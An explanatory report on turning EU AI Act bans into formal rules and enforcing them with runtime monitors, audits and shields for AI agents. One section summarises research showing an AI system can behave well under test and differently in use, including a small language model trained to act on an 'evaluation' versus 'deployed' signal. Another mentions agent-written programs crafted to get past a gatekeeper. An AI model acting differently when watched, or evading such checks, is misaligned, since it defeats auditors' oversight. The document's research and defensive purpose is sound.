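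Basin and colleagues therefore define safety more narrowly for enforcement. Every violation must include an event that the monitor could have blocked and after which nothing can restore compliance.

The 30-day correction rule fails this test for the same reason as the delivery rule. If the correction is to delete a sentence from Dana's file, the company can let the monitor delete it on day 29. This doesn't work if the correction is an apology from her supervisor. The company can instead rewrite the rule to end in an event that the monitor controls: "if a report is still open after 30 days, the assistant saves no more summaries". This has the same structure as the login rule. It does not guarantee that anybody will correct the file, but it gives the company a reason to.

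A monitor usually cannot control human decisions either. In the Danish agency's scam example, a monitor inside the chatbot could block the forged penalty notice, but it could not block the payment a parent makes in a banking app, and might not even observe it. "No user pays a fictitious charge" is a safety property that this monitor cannot enforce, so the engineer has to attach the control to an earlier event, such as the chatbot's request for money. If the chatbot makes payments for the user, the payment is a tool call and the monitor can block it.

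### Rules that compare runs

Suppose a phone company wants a rule that its chatbot's advice on contracts must not change when only the user's signs of vulnerability change. One user asks for a contract with plenty of data and gets the €15 plan. Another asks for the same thing, mentions that her husband has just died and that he always dealt with the bills, and gets the €60 plan. The difference between the two recommendations breaks the rule, but neither conversation breaks it on its own, because either plan could be the one the chatbot recommends to everybody.

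The rule can be written as a condition on every pair of runs s and t that the chatbot could produce:

if request(s) = request(t), then advice(s) = advice(t)

Here "request" means everything the user wrote except the signs of vulnerability. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named rules of this general kind *hyperproperties*. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. One can check whether a system obeys a property by examining its runs one at a time, but checking a hyperproperty requires considering the whole set of runs the system could produce.

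Schneider explained in 2000 why a monitor cannot enforce such rules directly. His example was information flow, where an observer must not be able to work out a secret from what the system does. Whether one run reveals the secret depends partly on what the system would have done if the secret had been different, which the monitor cannot observe.

He also noticed that removing runs, which can never break a safety property, can break a rule about information flow, because the remaining runs may be correlated with the secret even if the full set was not. A monitor that filters advice can cause the same problem. If it blocks the €15 plan more often when users mention a bereavement, the advice users receive depends on their vulnerability, even if the model treated everyone alike.

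One of two practical ways to check or enforce the advice rule is for a tester to send the chatbot both versions of the request and compare the answers. If the chatbot is deterministic, one clear difference proves a violation. Most chatbots choose their wording partly at random, so the tester has to compare how often each version of the request leads to each plan. No number of matching pairs proves that the rule holds for untested requests.

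The other way is to enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs. A filter could remove the signs of vulnerability before the request reaches the model. "No sign of vulnerability reaches the model" is a safety property, and if the filter catches every sign, the signs cannot influence the advice. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a rule that implies its absence. With this filter, however, the chatbot can no longer respond kindly to the widow or suggest that she take her time.

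### Decisions that people would not otherwise have taken

An engineer might turn one condition of the manipulation ban into the rule "no one takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken". That rule is a causal claim about a person, which a monitor cannot check from any single trace.

Suppose two customers have identical conversations with the phone company's chatbot, and both buy the €60 plan. One had decided on it before she opened the chat. The other would have bought the €15 plan if the chatbot had left him alone. The chatbot followed the rule with the first customer and broke it with the second, but the monitor receives the same trace for both, so it must give the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. Recording more helps only if the extra information shows what each customer would have done anyway.

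Treating the rule as a hyperproperty does not solve the problem, because the comparison requires the same customer to decide without the chatbot, which is not a run of the chatbot. A tester can reset the software and try again with one sentence changed, but cannot reset the customer. Evidence of the chatbot's effect therefore has to come from comparing groups. If 30 of 100 customers buy the expensive plan after using the chatbot, and 18 of 100 similar customers buy it without the chatbot, the chatbot probably caused about 12 extra sales, but the comparison does not identify which customers those were. A company can set a limit on the average effect and test it, but a monitor cannot apply that limit to a conversation in progress because it is a rule about a population.

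### Certifying a program before it runs

Some AI agents write programs of their own and run them. A company might prefer to approve each program in advance and then let it run unwatched. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no method of approval can get every case right under the following premises:

- The programs are deterministic, and their language can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
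- The rule depends only on what an observer can see the program do.
- Every decision must rest on a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

The gatekeeper in this theorem has two rulebooks, one for allowed programs and one for forbidden programs, and can analyse a program's code with no time limit. For each of three rules, Pérez-Acle asks whether the gatekeeper could use a rulebook to eventually identify, without error, every program that breaks the rule, or every program that obeys it.

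| Rule | Can a rulebook confirm every violation? | Can a rulebook confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| The program publishes the same output whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every input | No | No |

The proof for the forbidden operation uses Alan Turing's halting problem. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A rulebook that could confirm every safe program could therefore confirm that any endless computation is endless, which Turing's work rules out. For example, a short program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe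 would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

The rule about secrets is a hyperproperty and is even harder for a monitor to enforce. If two runs use different values of the secret, and one has published a number while the other has published nothing yet, the program may have leaked information about the secret, or the second run may just be slow.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit and see whether it breaks any of them. However, a program can run the gatekeeper's checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the program has time to do this, and the checker is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, which is no faster than running them in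 a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything they could damage.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs cause problems. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones tested, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Random instructions are a poor model of the code an agent writes, especially if the agent has something to gain from getting past the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is rare in ordinary programs but certain to arise in those written against the gatekeeper.

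A gatekeeper can work despite the theorem because it does not have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and it may turn away harmless programs that are in neither group. The verifier for extensions to the Linux kernel already works this way, admitting only programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle also recommends phrasing requirements as things a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can confirm them. This makes certification easier, but in this example the certificate would confirm only that the program published a statement, which could be false.

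A monitor that blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it is not affected. The checkpoint in front of Dana's personnel file only has to recognise an emotion label when the assistant tries to save one, without predicting whether it ever will.

### Inferring from tests how a system will behave

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the complete code and is held back by the limits of computation. An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually has much less, often only its answers to a set of test questions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what such answers can prove about the system's behaviour elsewhere. The theorem has three premises:

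- The tests cover a finite set of possible interactions.
- Systems can adjust their behaviour to signals that are correlated with testing, such as the format of a prompt.
- There are two possible systems that behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in others.

No test of behaviour within that set can therefore tell the two systems apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. A pass shows that a system behaves well under test, but the system may still behave badly in use, and more tests of the same recognisable kind do not help rule that out.

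The proof is short because the third premise already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations to address whether such pairs exist in practice. One is a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava. In the tests, where guardrails always marked the safe path, a robust agent failed in 0.009 per cent of runs, and an agent that took shortcuts whenever guardrails were sparse failed in 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the robust agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the shortcut-taking agent in 48.381 per cent.

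For the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions stated that it was under evaluation and another when they stated that it was deployed. It chose the right label every time on new prompts. With paraphrased instructions, it did so in only 15.9 per cent of cases, mostly because it produced no valid label. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model that behaves differently under test, at least when given an explicit signal. It is not evidence that commercial models do so, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour in tests implies deception.

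The possibility matters legally because the European Commission counts such behaviour as deceptive. Checking the rule "the system behaves in use as it does under test" means comparing runs, as with the rule about contract advice. An auditor who has only the test runs lacks the runs from actual use needed for that comparison.

Tests can still find violations, and they can measure how a system behaves in the situations they cover. The paper also suggests how to make them more informative. A system can treat tests differently only to the extent that it can recognise them, and Santos-Grueiro gives a bound:

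V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions between testing and use. I is the amount of information the system's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or used. If I is measured in nats, a value of 0.005 limits V to 10 percentage points, while a value of 0.5 places no limit on V. An auditor can lower I by drawing test questions from real conversations and removing any signs of the test. Even a difference of 10 percentage points is large if the behaviour is dangerous, and measuring I for a real chatbot would be hard.

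Another option is to examine the system's internal computations as well as its answers, since two systems that give the same answers may arrive at them differently. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods for doing this can provide guarantees.

The theorem limits what an auditor can infer from tests, but a monitor can still block outputs while the system is in use. If the support-line assistant kept emotion labels out of its summaries only while an auditor was testing it, the checkpoint on the personnel file could still stop labels that appeared after the audit.

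## What is lost when a ban is written as a formal rule?

The limits on monitors and tests apply even to a rule that expresses exactly what the law requires. Such a rule is also hard to write, because legal wording rarely translates exactly into predicates. Computer scientists began translating US privacy laws into logic in the 2000s, and in 2025 two groups published translations of parts of the AI Act's Article 5. The privacy work is much more complete, so it is the better guide to what goes wrong.

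### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose an engineer wants to translate this simplified ban: "An employer may not use AI to infer an employee's emotions from their voice, except for medical or safety reasons." The first step is to choose predicates, such as Infers, Employee, Medical and Safety. The second is to write the prohibition:

□ ¬(Infers ∧ Employee)

The box means "always", so the formula reads "at no point does the system infer an emotion from the voice of an employee". The third step adds the exceptions:

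□ (Infers ∧ Employee → Medical ∨ Safety)

In words, the rule is that whenever the system infers an emotion from an employee's voice, the reason must be medical or safety. The last step is to decide what makes each predicate true, including in doubtful cases. For example, someone has to decide whether "Dana's answers grew short" counts as an inferred emotion, and the logic cannot reveal whether that decision is wrong.

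The box belongs to temporal logic, which also has the "until" operator from the supervisor-approval rule. Laws often refer to the past, so translators add an operator for "previously", written ◆ here:

□ (Send → ◆Consent)

The English phrase "has previously consented" could mean either that the patient once consented or that her consent still stands. The formal rule "Always, if the hospital sends the record, the patient has previously consented" holds even if she consented in March and withdrew her consent in April, and the hospital sent the record in May. If withdrawal should count, the translator needs the operator "since", and the condition becomes "the patient has consented and has not withdrawn since".

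A temporal formula separates compliant runs from the rest, but it has no symbol for what *ought* to happen. Deontic logic adds one. O means "it is obligatory that", so

O ¬Infers

reads "it is obligatory that the system does not infer emotions", which is a prohibition. An action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it.

This matters when a law also lays down what to do after a breach. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, find several such duties in the Act. For example, providers must make high-risk systems comply and must take corrective action if a system does not. In standard deontic logic, the simplest kind, one natural translation contradicts itself:

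1. O(Comply)
2. O(Comply → ¬Correct)
3. ¬Comply → O(Correct)
4. ¬Comply

Lines 1 and 2 imply that the provider ought not to take corrective action, while lines 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. A lawyer would see no conflict. Lawniczak and Benzmüller avoid the contradiction by using a richer logic that has conditional obligations and distinguishes ideal duties from actual ones. The contradiction also depends on line 2, which assumes that a provider *must not* correct a compliant system. In a footnote, they mention a suggestion that "need not" might be the better reading, which would remove line 2 and therefore the contradiction.

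### US privacy law in logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) started from co-author Helen Nissenbaum's philosophical theory that privacy is a right to appropriate flows of personal information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. For instance, a patient's test results may go to her doctor, but the doctor may not pass them to people who have no part in her treatment. The paper expressed such norms in temporal logic and found that this could capture many of the privacy notions in three US laws, on health data, financial data and children's data online.

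In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) translated into formal logic every clause about disclosing information in HIPAA, which covers health information, and GLBA, which covers financial information. The translation ran to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

They sorted the clauses into permissions ("may disclose if") and restrictions ("may disclose only if"). A disclosure is lawful if it satisfies at least one permission and every restriction:

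lawful = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

An exception to a restriction adds an alternative. For example, a hospital may use psychotherapy notes only if the patient authorises it *or* the therapist who wrote them is using them for treatment. An exception to a permission instead adds a condition. For example, a hospital may report abuse, *and* it must tell the victim about the report.

Written as formal rules, HIPAA has 58 permissions, 7 restrictions and 19 exceptions, while GLBA has 5 restrictions, 10 exceptions and no explicit permissions. HIPAA forbids any disclosure it does not list, so if a translator forgets a permission, the system blocks a lawful disclosure and somebody will probably complain. GLBA allows any disclosure it does not forbid, so a forgotten restriction lets unlawful disclosures through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Article 5 of the AI Act also allows what it does not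 forbid, so translating it carries the same risk.

DeYoung and colleagues left out some sections, such as GLBA's requirement that companies "ensure the security and confidentiality" of customer records, because those sections describe no particular action. They kept other conditions as undefined predicates. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, and the formula contains a predicate for that suspicion, but only a person can say whether it is true.

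The translation also exposed ambiguities. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital give information to a public health authority for the purpose of controlling disease, but it was unclear whether that purpose limits only the original disclosure or also the authority's later uses of the information. Limiting later uses too protects patients better, but it could cause trouble in practice. For instance, if a doctor sent blood to a laboratory for testing and forgot to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory could not bill the patient.

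### An audit that returns the hard questions to people

Even when many predicates need a person, automating the rest can be useful. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, designed an algorithm that checks whatever the log can decide and returns the remaining conditions as a shorter rule.

The algorithm gives every condition one of three values: true, false or unknown. A condition may be unknown because it needs human judgment, because it concerns the future, or because the relevant record is in another database. One of the paper's examples is a rule with three conditions. A hospital may send someone's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. For each message, the rule is

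(Doctor ∧ Treatment) ∨ Consent

In a variation on the paper's example, a hospital sends a message about a patient's medication with the purpose label "test". The auditor does not yet have the database of doctors, and nobody has decided whether this test counts as treatment. The log contains no consent. The algorithm replaces each condition it knows with its value and simplifies:

(Doctor ∧ Treatment) ∨ false = Doctor ∧ Treatment

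This remainder is the input to the next round, when the database arrives.

| Round | Doctor | Treatment | Consent | Remaining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown | Unknown | False | Doctor ∧ Treatment |
| 2, if the recipient is not the patient's doctor | False | Unknown | False | None: the hospital broke the rule |
| 2, if the recipient is the patient's doctor | True | Unknown | False | Treatment |
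| 3, if a person decides that the test was treatment | True | True | False | None: the hospital kept the rule |

People are asked only the questions whose answers can still change the verdict. For example, if the recipient is not the patient's doctor, nobody has to decide what counts as treatment.

The rule applies to infinitely many possible messages, so the algorithm examines only those in the log and keeps a copy of the rule for messages that arrive later. Garg and colleagues prove that each round finishes, that the remainder gives the same verdict as the original rule however the log grows, and that it contains only conditions that cannot yet be decided from the log. The algorithm treats a missing consent record as "false" only if the log is known to contain every consent. Otherwise the value is "unknown", and the algorithm cannot yet report a violation.

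The same method works for the rule about Dana's personnel file. The trace and the staff directory settle two of its four conditions, and the remainder is "not (Emotion and FromVoice)", which somebody has to judge. If the model receives only transcripts, FromVoice is false and no judgment is needed.

In the HIPAA translation, 578 of the 881 conditions need human judgment. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would make 402 of those checkable by machine, leaving 176 that still need human judgment. A machine could then check every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. These figures are counts of conditions in the text of the law, so they do not measure how much work an auditor would save, which depends on how often each clause comes up.

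Some of the gains come from changing the organisation. DeYoung and colleagues describe a hospital information desk that can open only the patient directory and answers only directory requests. Nobody has to check the purpose of each disclosure, because the desk can serve only one purpose.

The algorithm can also run before an action. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, suggest adding the planned action to a hypothetical log to see whether it would keep the rule, break it, or keep it only under certain conditions, which the user can then check. DeYoung and colleagues warn that waiting for a person could delay patient care, so they would let hospital staff open records and have the access audited afterwards. Delay matters less when a company wants to add a remark about Dana's mood to her file.

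Some researchers have also tried to define the conditions that Garg and colleagues leave to people. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) treats purpose as a planning problem. Its audit algorithm compares a person's logged actions with the behaviour that would best serve the purpose, according to a model of the available choices and their expected rewards. If no such behaviour matches the log, the person was not acting for that purpose alone, and an auditor can conclude that they broke a rule of the form "use this only for treatment". A match proves much less, since a nosy nurse may open the same record as a conscientious one. The verdict also depends on how somebody builds the model and chooses the rewards.

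### Two translations of Article 5

Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and social scoring in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They did not encode the ban on reading emotions at work. In simplified notation, their rule for manipulation is

Subliminal(x) ∧ Purpose(x, distort behaviour) ∧ Consequence(x, harm) → Forbidden(x)

In the rule "If system x uses a subliminal technique, has the purpose of distorting behaviour, and has or may have harm as a consequence, then x is forbidden," every predicate in the condition is just a name. The software can't work out whether a technique is subliminal, so the user has to supply that as a fact.

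In the paper's tests, the software proved that a system with all the listed properties was forbidden, and it found a counterexample when one property was missing. This shows that the formula works as logic, but not that it matches the law. The formula omits manipulative and deceptive techniques, distortion as an effect, and the condition about decisions people would not otherwise have taken. A separate line defines harm as physical or psychological, which excludes financial harm. Although the paper prints the Act's final text beside the formula, the formula seems to follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques and those two kinds of harm.

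Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025), in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, took a more practical approach. Someone first describes an AI system using standard labels for its field of use, purpose, capabilities, data, subjects, location and risks. A program then compares the description with a pattern for each ban. They wrote the patterns in SHACL, a web standard for checking the structure of data, and in N3, which allows simpler if-then rules.

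The paper's worked example is a chatbot that impersonates a friend to trick someone into transferring money. The example's description already contains the labels "DeceptiveTechnique", "ImpairedDecisionMaking" and "Harm", so the program only has to match them. Whoever applied the labels had to judge whether the chatbot's behaviour counted as deceptive, and needed evidence about effects on people to apply "ImpairedDecisionMaking". The paper acknowledges that deciding such points takes legal interpretation and technical analysis, and it presents the tool as an aid to experts.

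The two translations of the manipulation ban have surprisingly little in common:

| Condition | Isabelle/HOL rule | N3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Deceptive |
| Distorted behaviour | A purpose of the system | A consequence, labelled as impaired decision-making |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Absent | Absent |
| Significant harm | Physical or psychological harm | Any harm of "extremely high" severity |

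Golpayegani and colleagues treat distorted behaviour as a consequence because providers rarely, if ever, state that their system's purpose is to distort behaviour, and because such effects often come to light only after launch. Either an objective or an effect satisfies the law's condition, so each translation covers half of it.

The Isabelle/HOL rule would not catch the chatbot in the Danish guide's fake penalty charge example, because the chatbot uses deception and causes financial loss. The N3 rule would catch it only if someone labelled the loss as extremely severe, though each victim loses a small amount. The N3 rule also omits the causal link that the Commission requires between the deceptive technique and the harm. It could therefore flag a system that deceives people harmlessly in one function and impairs their decisions in another.

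For the ban on reading emotions, the analysis by Golpayegani and colleagues lists employment or education as the field, emotion recognition as the capability, and a workplace or educational institution as the location. It doesn't restrict the purpose or the kind of data, so it is broader than the Commission's reading, which requires biometric data. Read literally, it would also cover an office assistant that can recognise emotions but never does.

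### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general words *open texture*. Lawmakers cannot settle every doubtful case in advance because they cannot foresee them all. A court decides a doubtful case when it arises, with the rule's purpose in mind. A formula, however, can be evaluated only if "Vehicle" has been set to true or false for the object in question.

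A translator can set the threshold in advance. Golpayegani and colleagues did this by turning "significant" harm into "extremely high" severity. DeYoung and colleagues faced a similar choice with a GLBA clause that requires banks to give customers an opportunity to object before sharing their data. An opportunity one second before the sharing would be useless, so the formula requires a minimum interval, *c*. The law gives no value for *c*, so somebody has to choose one. A fixed threshold gives consistent verdicts, but it will be wrong in some cases that a court would have decided differently.

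Leaving the word undefined and sending each case to a person avoids this, but the formula still determines which questions the person gets. Garg and colleagues discuss a rule that a records office must answer a request at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. In their example, Alice asks for her medical record on day 3 and the office replies on day 11. The algorithm leaves a person to judge whether the reply contained her record, and whether a reply was feasible on day 3 or day 7. It leaves out day 5 because the log has no entry for that day, although the office might easily have replied then.

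Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest handling vague wording in the Act with fuzzy logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A harm could then be "significant" to degree 0.6. This describes borderline cases better, but a shield must either block an action or allow it, so the engineer still needs a cut-off.

### Exceptions that defeat the rule

In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion. If a rule forbids all inference of employees' emotions and a system infers them, it breaks the rule. Learning that the purpose is medical changes nothing unless the rule already mentions medical purposes. In legal reasoning, however, an exception in a later paragraph can overturn a conclusion that seemed settled.

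DeYoung and colleagues wrote each exception into the formula of the clause it modifies. This works for a finished law, but each new exception requires changing a formula that someone has already checked. *Non-monotonic* logics can withdraw a conclusion when an exception applies. Lawniczak and Benzmüller recommend them for the AI Act but have not yet tried them, and Golpayegani and colleagues also leave exceptions to future work.

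Whichever logic the engineer uses, someone has to decide what the monitor does when nobody knows whether an exception applies. If it allows a use only when a medical reason is recorded, it blocks a lawful medical use until somebody records the reason. If it allows a use with no recorded reason, an employer can escape the ban by recording nothing. For Article 5(1)(f), the stricter default seems better because the employer knows its reason and can easily record it.

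### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is satisfied whenever A is false, so a system can have a perfect record under a rule that never applied to it.

DeYoung and colleagues found such a gap in GLBA itself. An outside company that receives customer data *from a financial institution* may pass it to another outside company only if the institution could lawfully have sent it there directly. Suppose a bank gives data to company A, which lawfully passes it to company B. Because B did not receive the data from a financial institution, the restriction does not apply when B passes it to company C. DeYoung and colleagues regard this as a loophole and propose a formula that covers any data that *originated* at a financial institution, however many companies have passed it on.

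Translating a law into a formal rule can also create a gap that the law does not have. The hospital rule in Garg and colleagues, who acknowledge that tags may be inaccurate, applies only to messages that the sender has tagged as containing health information. If the sender leaves the tag off, the message passes unchecked. Similarly, a provider that never applies the label "DeceptiveTechnique" to its chatbot will pass the N3 rule.

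An auditor should therefore ask how often a rule's trigger fired as well as how often the system broke the rule. If a company handled 50,000 support calls and the trigger for its emotion rule never fired, either the assistant never remarked on anyone's mood or the detector does not work. Sending a few summaries with obvious emotion labels through the system would help show which.

### When translators disagree

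Translations of the same rule can differ even between papers that share several authors. Garg and colleagues and Datta and colleagues both translate the three-condition hospital rule. In the earlier version, a program reads a message's purpose from its label, and a person decides only whether that purpose is a kind of treatment. In the later version, a person decides the whole question of purpose. The earlier version also accepts consent recorded at the same moment as the disclosure, while the later one requires consent beforehand. If a patient ticks a consent box on the form that sends her record, and the log gives both events the same time, the earlier version allows the disclosure and the later one forbids it.

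The English sentence doesn't settle the point, so whoever wrote the formulas had to choose a reading, and neither version is careless. Differences like this are hard to spot by reading the formulas but become obvious when both are run on the same case. Before any engineer writes a rule, a company could ask its lawyers for verdicts on a few dozen short scenarios, including borderline ones, and then check every translation against those verdicts.

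### Automating the translation

Translating a law by hand is slow. In *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021) automate part of the work by inferring access rules from manual audits. They prove that, for a general class of data policies, the inferred rules eventually become complete and manual audits are no longer necessary. In tests on synthetic medical records and the HIPAA rule, the inferred rules quickly became complete. The method suits policies that depend on recorded attributes, such as a person's role. It would be harder to apply to "significant harm", where two careful auditors might disagree for reasons not recorded in the log.

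Golpayegani and colleagues annotated Article 5 by hand, which was feasible because it has only a few clauses, but they doubt that people could label large numbers of AI systems that way. They suggest using language models with a fixed vocabulary of labels and safeguards against invented facts.

A model could also draft the formulas, but logic software would not catch the most serious kind of mistake. If a model left deceptive techniques out of the manipulation ban, the formula would still be well formed and the proofs would still succeed, as they did for the Isabelle/HOL encoding. A useful measure of accuracy for automatic translation must therefore compare the formula's results with conclusions that people reached independently from the legal text.

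## How do runtime monitors and shields stop an AI system from breaking a rule?

A company that has a formula it trusts still needs a program to apply it while the AI system runs. If that program is a shield, it may have to act several steps before a breach, because that is sometimes the last chance to prevent it. Researchers first solved this problem for hardware and for simple learning systems, where an engineer can describe everything that might happen next. The shields now available for AI agents work without such a description and guarantee less.

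### Shields built from a model of the environment

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. Their shield receives the design's inputs and outputs, and corrects an output only if it would break one of a few critical rules. An algorithm builds the shield from those rules alone, so the complexity of the design does not matter.

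Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous ones while learning. To build a shield, an engineer needs a rule in temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment that leaves out whatever doesn't affect the rule.

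Suppose a learner decides each minute whether a telephone line's backup team is on duty, and earns a reward for every minute the team is off. The rule is that no more than three callers may ever be waiting. The abstract model has four parts:

- At most one new call arrives each minute.
- If the team is already on duty and the learner chooses "on", the team answers one waiting call before any new call arrives.
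- If the team is off duty and the learner chooses "on", the team spends that minute logging in and answers nothing.
- If the learner chooses "off", the team answers nothing.

A state consists of the number of callers waiting and whether the team is on duty. Eight states obey the rule, but some of them might lead unavoidably to a breach. To find these, the algorithm treats the problem as a *safety game*. The shield chooses "on" or "off", and then the environment, playing to break the rule, chooses whether a call arrives. The algorithm starts with all eight states, removes any from which the shield cannot be sure of staying in the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining set W has this property:

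for every state s in W, there is an action a such that, for every response e of the environment, next(s, a, e) is in W

The members of W are the *winning states*. In this example, the first pass removes one state, in which three callers are waiting and the team is off duty. That state obeys the rule, but a new call would bring the queue to four whatever the learner chose. The second pass removes nothing, which leaves seven winning states. The shield permits a choice only if all its possible outcomes are winning states:

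| Callers waiting | Permitted if the team is off duty | Permitted if the team is on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On or off | On or off |
| 1 | On or off | On or off |
| 2 | On | On |
| 3 | Nothing (losing state) | On |

Suppose two callers are waiting, the team is off duty, and the learner chooses "off". The shield changes the choice to "on", because a new call would otherwise put the line in the losing state. A check that looked only one minute ahead would allow "off", because at most three callers would then be waiting. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that acts before the learner does and gives it a list of permitted actions.

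If the run starts in a winning state, the shield always has a permitted choice, and every permitted choice leads to another winning state. The rule therefore holds at every step, even while the learner is choosing badly. This assumes that the model covers everything the environment can do, that the shield knows the true state, and that every choice passes through the shield. The first assumption fails if two calls arrive in one minute. If three callers are already waiting, the queue then reaches four even with the team on duty. The engineer could correct the model to allow two calls a minute, but the algorithm would then find no winning states, because the team could not keep up.

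### Why language models do not fit this method

Nobody has a usable model of what a customer will write next or what a web page will contain. A model that allows any reply would be correct, but for a rule that depends on how people respond, it would probably leave no state from which a shield could guarantee that the rule is kept.

The number of possible actions is also a problem. The telephone shield handles only two, "on" and "off", but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of sentences, so no table can list the permitted ones.

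Tool calls are easier to check because each has a name and a fixed set of fields. Most recent work on shields for AI agents therefore checks tool calls and the data that passes through them. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

One reason is that these systems do not solve the safety game. Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks whether at least one continuation of the trace would obey the rules. On the telephone line, this check would accept the losing state, because it is possible that no more calls will arrive. The weaker check is enough only if every breach is a tool call by the agent, because the shield can always refuse such a call.

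ProbGuard (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, learns a model of the agent's behaviour, estimates the risk of a future violation, and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold, according to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026). This can stop a run before it reaches a dead end. However, the estimate may be wrong, and a lower threshold catches more violations but also causes more needless interventions.

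### What the rules can express

In AgentSpec (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, an engineer could write a rule that when the support-line assistant calls the saving tool, and the destination is a personnel file, the system must stop the call. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *VIGIL* that AgentSpec bases each decision on one pending action and cannot use evidence from elsewhere in the trace.

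Agent-C's rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current contents of a database. One rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by email, and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rule and the trace into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then checks whether the next call is acceptable.

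Li and colleagues' system, VIGIL, can also require two steps to involve the same value. In a recorded run from a driving task, an agent estimated how a camera had moved and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. It validated the final output but never the estimate. A VIGIL rule can require the agent to validate that same estimate before using it, so validating another file first would not count.

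Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid information about who may approve refunds. The guarantee describes what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the approved limit. If either part fails, their system, ContrAgent, reports which one. This could help when a provider and a deployer share responsibility for a control, because the report would distinguish a missing staff directory from a misbehaving assistant.

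*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, which connects several monitors to one agent and combines their verdicts. AgenticRV has no rule language of its own. In Ferrando's example, an agent repairs a computer system and then reports on the incident. One monitor checks that somebody approved the repair and that the agent recently made a backup point. Another checks where the report is going and whether it contains a secret key.

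### What happens after a block

Agent-C intervenes while the model is still producing the tool call. If the model's weights are available, Agent-C can discard the unacceptable part of the call and have the model continue from that point. With commercial models, it has to resubmit the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the agent's record, which the model receives at its next step.

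The other systems check a finished call before the tool runs. VIGIL refuses the call and identifies the event that caused the problem. The company decides whether to halt the run, ask the user, or restore an earlier state. ContrAgent can block the call, redirect it to a safer one, or refer it to a person. It also returns an explanation to the model, for instance that the model must check the refund policy first.

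Ferrando points out an easy mistake. Suppose a monitor enforces "no unapproved request" and moves permanently to "broken" when the agent makes one. The shield blocks the request, so no harm results, but the monitor stays in the "broken" state, so the shield blocks every later request, including approved ones. Resetting the monitor would erase the approvals it had recorded. Ferrando's solution is to separate attempts from completed effects. An auditor's record keeps both, but the shield uses only completed effects to decide whether to allow each new request. In the experiments, an agent that had tried to send a secret report could still send a public one afterwards.

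### What the tests found

The systems' tests measured different things, so the figures below do not rank them.

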